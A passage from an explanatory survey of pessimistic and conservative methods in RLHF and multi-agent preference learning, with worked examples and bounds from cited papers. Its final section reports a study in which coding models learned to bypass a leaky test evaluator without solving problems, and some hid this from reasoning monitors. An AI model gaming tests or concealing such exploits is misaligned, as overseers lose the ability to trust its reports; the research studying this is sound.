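where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average features of the policy's responses, and $f$ the size of the plausible set. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The first term is the usual estimate. The second is the penalty $b$, which grows as the policy's responses move in directions that the comparisons did not test.

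The penalty includes the reference point $v$ because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. If every response had the same value on some feature, no comparison would test that feature's weight, and the penalty could become very large because of a feature that cannot affect the choice. Subtracting $v$ prevents this. Zhu and his co-authors suggest using the most common features in the data as $v$.

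With high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and grows in proportion to how poorly the data cover the best policy. In the worst case, provably no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. By contrast, there is a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximises reward under the most likely weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has.

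More data can fail to help if it covers the wrong responses. Suppose people compare responses A and B thousands of times and find A better, but compare C with A only once. C is worse than A by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward is the highest value the model allows, because raising it always makes the recorded win more probable. An agent that maximises the estimated reward then picks C. Averaged over both possible outcomes of the comparison, the agent's loss is 0.27, and more comparisons between A and B do not reduce it. A pessimistic agent would stay with A, because C could win once and still be worse.

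The guarantee has a large constant, which includes a factor of about 5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5. The factor grows because people nearly always choose a response that is far better than the alternative, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. Offsetting that increase would take nearly 900 times as many comparisons.

The method also cannot be applied unmodified to a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty serves as an approximation, since it keeps the policy near the data. This explains why the penalty might work but does not prove that it does, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably raise the gold reward at a given KL distance.

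### Pessimistic reward models

Later work tries to make pessimism practical for language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that standard training lacks pessimism because it maximises the estimated reward as if it were exact. The criticism extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If two actions have almost equal estimates, these methods favour the one with the slightly higher estimate, even if that estimate is far less certain.

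One remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single adjusted reward from such a distribution, which can replace the ordinary score in training. It also discusses three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately: average them, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose three models give one response 1.2, 0.9 and 0.0, and all give another 0.6. The second response scores 0.6 under every rule. The first scores higher under averaging, at 0.7, but lower if we take the lowest score, 0, or subtract the variance once, which gives 0.44. These last two rules help only if the models' scores differ on the responses they score wrongly.

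*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains a single reward model to be pessimistic, using a method called PET. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. First, it samples 64 responses to each prompt from a policy and selects the one that the current reward model scores highest. Second, it updates the reward model to lower that response's score relative to the score of a reference response, while another term in the loss keeps the model's predictions of the recorded comparisons accurate. The updates can lower an overrated response's score a long way, but not the score of a response that people did prefer, because that would make the predictions less accurate.

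Xu and his co-authors tested PET on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model, and had a larger model judge its summaries against summaries written by people. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of these comparisons and the policy trained on the pessimistic one won 40.8%. With a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2%, so in this test pessimism made the penalty unnecessary but did little better than it. The result was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was available. PET scored 98.3 on that task and the best alternative scored 95.0.

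The theorem behind PET assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward. It then guarantees that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as best-of-n sampling with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the resulting policy. This guarantee does not apply to the winning summariser, because reinforcement learning had moved it 114 nats from its reference policy, whereas best-of-64 sampling moves a policy by at most about 3.2 nats. The summariser's good performance is still an encouraging experimental result.

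*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty with a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, and the error serves as the penalty. On school mathematics problems, selecting the best of 512 answers by the reward model alone gave an accuracy of 71.5%, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

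However, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model, gave 80.3%. On two other benchmarks the penalty alone did better than the combination of the two. The gap was widest on a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics on which the small network had trained, where the penalty alone scored 22.1% and the combination 11.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from preferring typical answers, which works when the model's typical answer is often right. It would presumably help less on tasks where the best answer is unusual. The basic guarantee also requires the error in predicting features to be at least as large as the error in the reward, and there is no general reason why it should be. The paper proves an advantage over ordinary best-of-n only in a simplified linear setting.

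### An adversarial world model

The most ambitious version of the view applies pessimism to an agent's whole picture of the world. Its proponents claim that the same method could make an agent truthful and prevent it from tampering with its own feedback.

1. The agent acts in the world and records what it observes and what rewards it receives.
2. An adversary learns a world model, which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. The model must fit the record almost as well as the best available one. A set tolerance fixes how much worse it may be, and complicated models can incur an extra charge.
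3. Within that tolerance, the adversary picks the world model in which the agent earns the least.
4. The agent trains inside this model, then goes back to the real world and collects more data.

Suppose every lie in the record earned the lowest possible reward. One world model that fits this record assigns that reward to all lies, and another assigns it only to lies that people detect. An ordinary learner might settle on the second and learn to lie when people won't detect it. The adversary chooses the first because it gives the agent less reward. Even a subtle lie of a kind no person has encountered then earns the minimum, so the agent can try it during training and learn to avoid it. The same argument applies to tampering if every attempt in the record failed and earned the minimum.

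Proponents also apply the idea to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. A system guards a diamond, and people want a truthful report on whether it is still there. They train a reporter on labelled video, but the labels fit both a reporter that states what the system knows and one that predicts what a human viewer would believe. If the diamond is stolen and the video still looks normal, only the truthful reporter will report it missing. The pessimistic solution is to keep many reporters that fit the labels and assume the diamond is gone if any of them reports it missing, which works as long as at least one of them is truthful.

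Pessimism works only if the tolerance, which is how far a world model's loss can exceed the best model's before the adversary can no longer use it, is set well. For example, the best model might have a loss of 1.00, a model in which all lies are punished 1.02, and a superstitious model in which taking a ferry on a Tuesday leads to disaster 1.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent avoids lying but still takes Tuesday ferries, as desired. With 0.01, the adversary cannot use the model in which all lies are punished, and with 0.15, the agent refuses to take Tuesday ferries. Nothing guarantees that useful suspicions will have lower losses than useless ones. If the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent cannot act.

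Proponents reply that data on actions that turned out well limit the disasters the adversary can propose. They add that developers could restrict the pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and leave the agent neutral about everything else. They also say that an idealised pessimistic agent that learns from a mentor provably does at least as well as the mentor. They regard excessive caution as a relatively safe way to fail.

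The weaker part of the argument is its reliance on the labelled record. If annotators missed some lies and rewarded them, a model that punishes all lies will have a higher loss on that record. Annotators would therefore have to catch nearly every lie in the data, although the method is meant to deal with lies that people cannot catch. They could use examples in which lies are easy to catch, but the adversary would still have to generalise correctly from them. Adversarial training can also be unstable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* identifies this as the main difficulty with such methods, because the policy has to keep adapting to a changing reward model. An adversarial world model would be much harder to train than a reward model for summaries.

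### Limiting optimisation itself

A related approach keeps the proxy but limits how far the agent optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward starts to fall as the agent keeps optimising the proxy, and derives when training should stop.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction earn more of that reward. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until the policy meets a side, then moves it along that side. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first, but it may fall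 once the policy is moving along a side.

For example, a delivery robot spends half its time on open floor and half near people. It hurries for a share $x$ of its time on open floor and a share $y$ of its time near people. The proxy reward is $x + 0.5y$ and the true reward is $x - 0.3y$, so the angle between them is 43 degrees.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
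| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Always hurries on open floor | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.775 |
| Always hurries everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Once the robot always hurries on open floor, $x$ cannot rise. The robot can then raise the proxy only by hurrying more near people, which lowers the true reward.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance travelled drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the gain per unit is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second. A bound of 45 degrees sets the threshold at 0.79, so training stops at the corner, where the true reward is highest. If the true reward were $x + 0.3y$, which is also within 45 degrees of the proxy, the same rule would stop training at a true reward of 1.225, even though continuing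 to the end would give 1.3.

If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case true reward among those that training passes through. Otherwise, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a decline in true reward. Karwowski and his co-authors also derive an objective that finds the best worst case among all policies. This objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty for the part of a policy's behaviour at right angles to the proxy, which makes it conservative.

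Tests of the rule used small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule eliminated every such fall, but average losses were between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Many runs probably lost reward for protection they did not need. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

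Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some limit becomes unavoidable as agents become more capable. They model an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns anything about the environment. An ignorant agent is useless but harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over. An agent that perfectly pursues an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The researchers define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between the outcomes these two agents produce.

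Its main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is slightly more than the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent would bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and a $p$ of one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, or 4 billion if $p$ were one in a billion.

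These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, but real reward models generalise from one outcome to others. A second theorem allows for this by grouping similar outcomes that share a reward, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may all be out of reach together. But if a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in at least one of the groups, $p$ would be close to one and the minimum in the example would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem is best read as stating conditions under which a fixed proxy is hopeless, and whether real tasks meet those conditions is an open question.

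The paper's positive result concerns an agent that maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for departing from the best ignorant policies. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will do better than those policies, as long as some of them can turn out better than others. The theorem does not identify the right strength, and the improvement could be tiny. The abstract's claim that the right constraint yields valuable outcomes is therefore stronger than what the paper proves. The paper also acknowledges that limiting capability limits the good an agent can do, and suggests letting the agent keep learning what people want.

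### What the guarantee takes for granted

The basic proof requires the true reward to lie inside the set that the agent considers plausible, so that the penalty covers the error. More data make this set smaller but do not ensure that it contains the true reward. Suppose a flattering answer has a true reward of 0.6 and an honest one 0.8, but annotators overrate flattery by 0.3. With 10,000 ratings of each, the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty is 0.01, and the pessimistic scores are 0.89 for flattery and 0.79 for honesty. The agent therefore chooses flattery, and further ratings make it more confident in that choice. The stopping rule has the same weakness. Karwowski and his co-authors warn that if the real angle is larger than the assumed bound, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

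The proof also assumes a single decision-maker whose policy alone determines the true reward. A group of agents can meet this assumption if one trainer sets their joint policy and they all share one reward, but the data must then cover a good joint policy. When agents choose their policies separately, as the two robots did, a penalty that is large enough to cover the proxy's error now may be too small after the other agents change their policies.

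## The case for building caution around each agent's deviations

Whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium depends on what each agent could gain by deviating, but the data often leave out deviations. If every agent assumes the worst about unrecorded behaviour, a joint policy can seem stable merely because nobody tried the alternatives. Some researchers conclude that caution has to work differently with several agents. They argue that a learner should assume the worst about the rewards of the joint policy it proposes, but the best about what each agent could get by deviating from it.

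### Two games with the same data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use two small games in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show why data on an equilibrium are not enough to find it. Both games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player picks A1 or A2, and the column player picks B1 or B2. The numbers are the row player's rewards, which the column player wants to keep low.

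| | Game 1: B1 | Game 1: B2 | Game 2: B1 | Game 2: B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, the row player gets 0.5 more from A1 than from A2 whatever the column player does, and the column player always loses 0.5 less with B1 than with B2. So the equilibrium is (A1, B1). Game 2 swaps the 1 and the 0, which moves the equilibrium to (A2, B2).

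Suppose the data contain only (A1, B1) and (A2, B2). Both outcomes have a reward of 0.5 in both games, so the data look the same whichever game produced them. The data still include each game's equilibrium, and in a single-agent problem, data on the best policy would be enough for a pessimistic learner.

No method can do well in both games. Let $p$ be the probability that the row player picks A1, and $q$ the probability that the column player picks B1. In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap is the most the row player could get against the column player's policy, minus the least the column player could concede against the row player's. In game 1 the best replies are A1 and B1, and in game 2 they are A2 and B2, which gives

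$$\mathrm{Gap}_1 = \left(1 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{p}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p+q}{2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Gap}_2 = \tfrac{1+q}{2} - \tfrac{1-p}{2} = \tfrac{p+q}{2}$$

The two gaps always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however much data of this kind the learner has. Choosing (A1, B1) gives a gap of 0 in game 1 and 1 in game 2. Tossing a coin for every move gives 0.5 in both.

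Ordinary pessimism hides the problem. Suppose both players know that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each assumes the worst about the unrecorded outcomes, so the row player takes them to be 0 and the column player takes them to be 1. Neither player then has a reason to leave either (A1, B1) or (A2, B2). Both outcomes have an estimated gap of zero, although one has a true gap of 1.

To tell the two games apart, the learner needs evidence of what happens when one player deviates and the other does not. Human comparisons between the two recorded outcomes would not provide it, because those outcomes have equal rewards in both games and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split in each. Comparing (A1, B1) with (A1, B2) would help. Someone judging for the row player would prefer (A1, B1) 38% of the time in game 1 and 62% of the time in game 2, so a majority vote over 43 such comparisons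 would identify the right game about 95% of the time.

In both games, the row player's reward is a sum of one term for each player's move, like the rewards of the robots in separate aisles, so the moves do not interact. The difficulty is that A1 appears only with B1, and A2 only with B2, so a learner cannot separate the two terms using these data. In such cases, data on each agent's own actions are enough only if the agents' actions vary separately.

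### How much the data must cover

The argument goes back to *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), which shows that missing data on a single deviation can keep a learner from the equilibrium. In its example, the data include three of the four outcomes, with rewards of 0.25 for (A1, B1), 0.5 for (A1, B2) and 0.75 for (A2, B2). The reward for (A2, B1) is missing and could be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the equilibrium is (A1, B1), and if it is 1, the equilibrium is (A2, B2). If both players choose between their actions with equal probability, the equilibrium gap is 0.25 in either case, and no joint policy guarantees a smaller gap.

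Cui and Du prove that in two-player zero-sum games the data must cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player, and that this is also enough. Their algorithm keeps a separate pessimistic estimate for each player. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Nash gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{m}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the two players, $H$ is the number of steps in a game and $m$ is the number of recorded games. $C^*$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the equilibrium, or a deviation from it by one player, could visit some situation more often than the data do. Halving the gap takes four times as much data.

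No weaker condition works for every game, but some games do not need this one. For instance, if rewards cannot exceed 1 and a player already earns 1, no unrecorded deviation could earn that player more. Cui and Du note that Zhong and colleagues reached a similar condition at the same time, in 2022, for games whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

Zhang and colleagues extend these results to comparisons and to any number of agents, whose interests may conflict only in part. Each comparison is between two trajectories, which are records of whole games, and has a separate label for each agent. The researchers measure how much uncertainty the data $D$ leave about a joint policy $\pi$ by

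$$U_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left\lVert \bar\psi_h(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\right\rVert_{(\Sigma^r)^{-1}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left\lVert \psi(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\right\rVert_{(\Sigma^P_h)^{-1}}\right]$$

Here $\psi$ lists the known features of a state $s_h$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}_h$ at step $h$, and $\bar\psi_h$ is the same list labelled with the step. As in Zhu and colleagues' method, the matrix $\Sigma^r$ records how much the compared trajectories differed in each direction. The matrix $\Sigma^P_h$ records what the data show about the next state. Both matrices include the small constant $\lambda$. Each norm is large when a feature points in a direction that the data barely cover.

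The table below lists three coverage conditions, each requiring $U_D$ to be small for a different set of policies. Here $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium, and $(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ is the joint policy in which only agent $i$ deviates from $\pi^*$. The last column applies the conditions to the two robots at the narrow passage, with "A goes, B waits" as the equilibrium.

| Coverage | What must be small | What the robots' data must include |
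|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | A goes, B waits |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | Also both going and both waiting |
| Uniform | $\max_\pi U_D(\pi)$ | All four joint actions |

Their first theorem is that single-policy coverage is not enough, and the two games prove it. Their second is that some algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium under unilateral coverage.

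Unilateral coverage can require far less data than uniform coverage. With ten agents and five actions each, an equilibrium without randomness needs data on 41 joint actions in each state it can lead to, while uniform coverage needs data on 9.8 million. This advantage disappears if the agents randomise over all their actions, because the equilibrium then produces every joint action. Meeting the condition can also be unpleasant, since the robots' data would have to include collisions, which someone would have to cause or simulate.

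The measure $U_D$ has a flaw when the data are comparisons. In the two games, comparing the recorded outcomes reveals only the difference between their rewards, so the reward part of $U_D(\pi^*)$ never falls below $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The proof of the first theorem assumes that enough comparisons can make $U_D(\pi^*)$ arbitrarily small, which is false for a fixed $\lambda$. Comparing all four outcomes would still leave the reward part at $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$ or more, so the second theorem would guarantee little in these games even with complete data.

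A reference point would solve this problem, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' method. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines coverage this way, by how well the data determine the difference in reward between a policy and a baseline policy. With (A2, B2) as the baseline, comparisons between the two recorded outcomes cover (A1, B1) well. The two Nash gaps still add up to 1, so the first theorem's conclusion still holds, although its proof has to be corrected.

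### Minimising a cautious estimate of the gap

The algorithm behind the second theorem looks for a joint policy that would be nearly stable even if the learner's uncertainty turned out badly. It fits a reward for each agent and keeps every reward that remains plausible given the comparisons. It then scores each joint policy by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\, \overline{V}_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) - \underline{V}_i(\pi) \,\right]$$

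where $\underline{V}_i(\pi)$ is a low estimate of what agent $i$ gets if everyone follows $\pi$, and $\overline{V}_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i})$ is a high estimate of what it could get from its best policy if the others follow $\pi$. The algorithm returns the joint policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest score. If the estimates hold,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \text{errors for } \pi^* \text{ and deviations from it by one agent}$$

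The first step holds because the score is never less than the gap, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the lowest score. The last holds because an equilibrium has a true gap of zero, so its score is entirely estimation error. The single-agent guarantee has the same structure, but here the error also includes the deviations, so the data must cover them.

In the earlier robot example, suppose the data determine every reward except those for a collision, which could be anywhere from −4 to 4 for each robot. The faulty reward model puts them at 4, but their true value is −4.

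| Joint action | Gap under the faulty model | Cautious estimate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goes, one waits | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both go | 0 | 16 | 10 |

A learner that trusts the faulty model sends both robots into the passage. The cautious estimate for "both go" is 16, because each robot might get −4 from the collision when it could have got 4. The algorithm therefore has one robot go and the other wait. The estimate for this choice is 3, because the waiting robot gets 1 and might get 4 by going, and no randomised policy has a lower estimate. Data on collisions would reduce this estimate to zero. In the two zero-sum games, the same calculation gives 1 for each recorded outcome, whereas ordinary pessimism gave zero.

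But the search takes a lot of computation. With five actions and 20 states, a single agent already has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, and the algorithm has to compare joint policies, including randomised ones. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming can solve them one step at a time. For general games with many agents, researchers know no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium, even when the rewards are known. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and in their experiments they replace it with a simpler penalty on joint actions that are rare in the data.

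### Corrupted comparisons

The guarantees so far assume that every label comes from the true rewards through the Bradley–Terry formula. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) allows an attacker to inspect the whole dataset and change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it in any way. Its algorithms estimate rewards and future values with methods that tolerate some bad data, then minimise an estimate of the Nash gap.

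Under uniform coverage, the gap is at most a constant times

$$Hn\left(\frac{e^{H+\sqrt{\log(n/2\delta\varepsilon)}}}{\xi_R} + \frac{H\sqrt d+\gamma}{\xi_P}\right)\varepsilon \;+\; Hn\,\frac{H\sqrt d+\gamma}{\xi_P}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{poly}(d)}{m}}$$

For unilateral coverage, let $K = C_R^{-1/2} + C_P^{-1/2} + T_1^{-1/2}$, which is smaller when coverage is better. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is then at most

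$$K n H^2\left(d^{3/4}\sqrt{H\varepsilon} \;+\; \sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)/m}\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$, $m$ | Number of agents; number of comparisons |
| $H$, $d$ | Number of steps in a game; number of features |
| $\varepsilon$ | Fraction of the dataset that the attacker changed |
| $\delta$, $\gamma$ | Permitted chance that the bound fails; amount of noise in the rewards |
| $\xi_R$, $\xi_P$ | How well the data cover their least explored direction, for rewards and for transitions |
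| $C_R$, $C_P$ | How well the data cover an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations, for rewards and for transitions |
| $T_1$ | Number of steps the algorithm spends searching for an unfavourable reward |
| $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ | An unspecified power of $d$ |

In both bounds, more comparisons shrink only the last term. The term with $\varepsilon$ sets a floor that no amount of equally corrupted data can lower. This floor is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage, but scales with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under unilateral coverage. If 1% of the data are corrupt, the relevant factor is 0.01 under uniform coverage and 0.1 under unilateral coverage. Halving the floor under unilateral coverage requires removing three quarters of the corruption. Nika and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the square root.

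Uniform coverage has two drawbacks. Its bound contains the factor $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for a game of ten steps and which the paper's summary of its bounds leaves out. The condition also cannot hold for a game written as a table with one feature per joint action, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no comparison, so $\xi_R$ is zero. The unilateral condition avoids the second problem because it also measures the equilibrium and its deviations through differences.

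One step in the argument for unilateral coverage needs an independent check. The algorithm searches for a plausible reward under which the equilibrium has a large gap, so it must change the reward in a direction that widens the gap. That direction depends on the equilibrium, which is unknown, so the algorithm substitutes the average difference in features between the two behaviour policies that supplied the first and second trajectories of each pair. If the two policies are the same, which the coverage condition permits, this difference averages zero whatever the right direction is. The paper has no experiments that could show how much the substitution matters.

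To make the computation manageable, Nika and colleagues also use a weaker kind of stability, the coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, a signal could pick one of the two robots at random to go first. Each robot would then average 2, compared with −0.5 if it ignored the signal and always went, or 0.5 if it always waited.

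This adds only $Hn^2/T_2$ to the bound, where $T_2$ is the number of rounds in which the agents adjust to one another. The running time no longer depends on the number of joint actions, but it includes a term $(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. With ten agents, 100 features and 1% corruption, this term is about 65 trillion, ignoring constants. A shared signal does not reduce the need for coverage either, because the gaps in the two zero-sum games still add up to 1.

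The corruption model can also describe honest annotators who share a bias. In the earlier example, annotators overrated a flattering answer by 0.3. If they compared it with the honest answer, the bias would raise the flattering answer's share of the choices from 45% to 52.5%, much as if an attacker had changed 7.5% of the labels. The theory can cover biased feedback, which ordinary pessimism could not, but at that level of corruption the bound is too loose to rule out flattery.

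### Policies that compete for approval

A similar game arises when developers train a single language model with a preference model instead of a reward model. A preference model takes two responses and predicts the chance that people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model's scores, it can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, whatever policy produced the alternatives. Such a policy is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game between two policies.

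*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that data on a good policy are not enough in this setting either. The earlier counterexamples do not prove this, because the chances that A beats B and that B beats A must add up to 1, but a small example can meet that condition. Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, which win equally often against each other. In one possible world, A beats an unrecorded response C 70% of the time and B always loses to C. In another, A and B swap roles. The best policy is always choosing A in the first world and always choosing B in the second, but the data are the same in both. Even the best compromise wins only about 41% of the time against its strongest rival in at least one of the worlds.

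Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, propose a pessimistic algorithm for this game, with a KL penalty on both policies. It keeps all the preference models that fit the data well and scores each policy against its toughest rival under the least favourable of these models. With $m$ comparisons, the chosen policy falls short of the equilibrium by at most

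$$4\beta\sqrt{C/m}, \qquad \beta^2 = 2\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate preference models and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The coefficient $C$ compares the squared error that a preference model can make on contests between the equilibrium policy and any rival with its average squared error on the recorded contests. With a million candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, a shortfall of at most 0.05 takes about 215,000 comparisons multiplied by $C$.

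Since $C$ allows for any rival, it closely resembles unilateral coverage. Ye and colleagues claim that a sharper analysis gives a more flexible condition, similar to one that Zhang, Bai and Jiang proposed for Markov games in 2023. But Ye and colleagues doubt that data for language models meet the original condition. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two models from Google's Gemma family, one of which might supply data for training the other.

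A large divergence does not prove that $C$ is large, because $C$ depends on errors in predicted preferences, and a preference model may generalise well to responses that were very unlikely in the data. But nobody has shown that $C$ is small in practice. The researchers turn to collecting new comparisons during training, and their experiments test that approach but not the pessimistic algorithm.

### Stable outcomes that are bad for people

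Caution about deviations matters most when agents' interests conflict. If all agents share one reward and the data cover the best joint policy, ordinary pessimism is enough. If it finds a joint policy whose reward is within 0.1 of the highest possible, no agent can gain more than 0.1 by deviating, so with five agents the Nash gap, the sum of these gains, is at most 0.5. This argument fails in zero-sum games because no joint policy is best for both players.

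The shared-reward case also shows that a low gap is a poor goal on its own. Suppose two robots both get 10 if they use the north aisle, 1 if they use the south aisle and 0 if they choose different aisles. Using the south aisle together is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The gap is zero whether they both go north or both go south, so even with perfect data on all four outcomes, an algorithm that only minimises the gap could choose either. Maximising the shared reward would lead it to choose north.

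When agents' interests conflict, minimising the gap can select the worse outcome. Suppose two sales agents, rewarded according to sales, can each be honest or exaggerate. Both get 3 if both are honest and 2 if both exaggerate. If only one exaggerates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Mutual honesty has a gap of 2 because each agent could gain 1 by exaggerating. Mutual exaggeration has a gap of zero, so the algorithm selects it, although both agents do worse. Customers also lose, and their preferences are not part of the calculation. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the labels record what each agent prefers, so anyone else's interests count only if the developer builds them into the agents' rewards.

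Stability still has some value to people. If the agents have separate owners or keep learning after deployment, a good joint policy may not last when one agent can gain by abandoning it. If one developer fixes all the policies, the agents can't act on that gain, so the gap matters much less. A developer who needs stability could limit the gap and then choose, from the joint policies within that limit, the one with the highest pessimistic estimate of people's reward. In the sales example, this would fail under a strict limit because mutual exaggeration is the only equilibrium. The developer would then have to change what the agents are rewarded for.

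## The case for better feedback and outside checks

A conservative objective affects what an agent learns during training, but it does not correct the faulty proxy. It also stops shaping the agent when training ends, but deployed agents keep reading one another's code, plans and notes. Some researchers therefore prefer to repair the proxy with new feedback, or to check the agents' output before anyone relies on it.

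The main evidence that agents need such checks after training comes from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues at Meta. The proxy in this study is a programmed evaluator that runs software tests and reports a pass or a fail, not a learned model of human preferences. The results therefore show how an exploit can spread between agents, but they are not direct evidence about the errors of reward models.

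### Training on a leaky evaluator

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems, and kept another 163 problems for evaluation. Most of the reward came from passing a leaky evaluator, whose tests a program could bypass without solving the problem. A strict evaluator blocked the known bypasses, but the researchers used it only for auditing, not for the reward. They counted a submission as a confirmed bypass if it contained a known bypass method, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 confirmed cases by hand and found no mistakes.

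Before this stage, the models were trained on roughly 47,000 synthetic documents about the testing environment. The documents described the bypasses and called them misaligned, yet all four models learned to use them. In a separate version, the instructions described the bypasses instead, and forbidding them there delayed and reduced their use but did not stop it. The runs that began with the documents also included a mild KL penalty, a common conservative measure, but the models still learned to use the bypasses. The study did not test stronger penalties.

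One simple outside check is to read the reasoning that a model writes before its code. In the runs with documents, the two Qwen models openly mentioned the bypass in about 70% of confirmed cases. The Llama and Gemma models almost never did, so a monitor that read only their reasoning would have missed nearly all of their bypasses.

### What untrained agents copied

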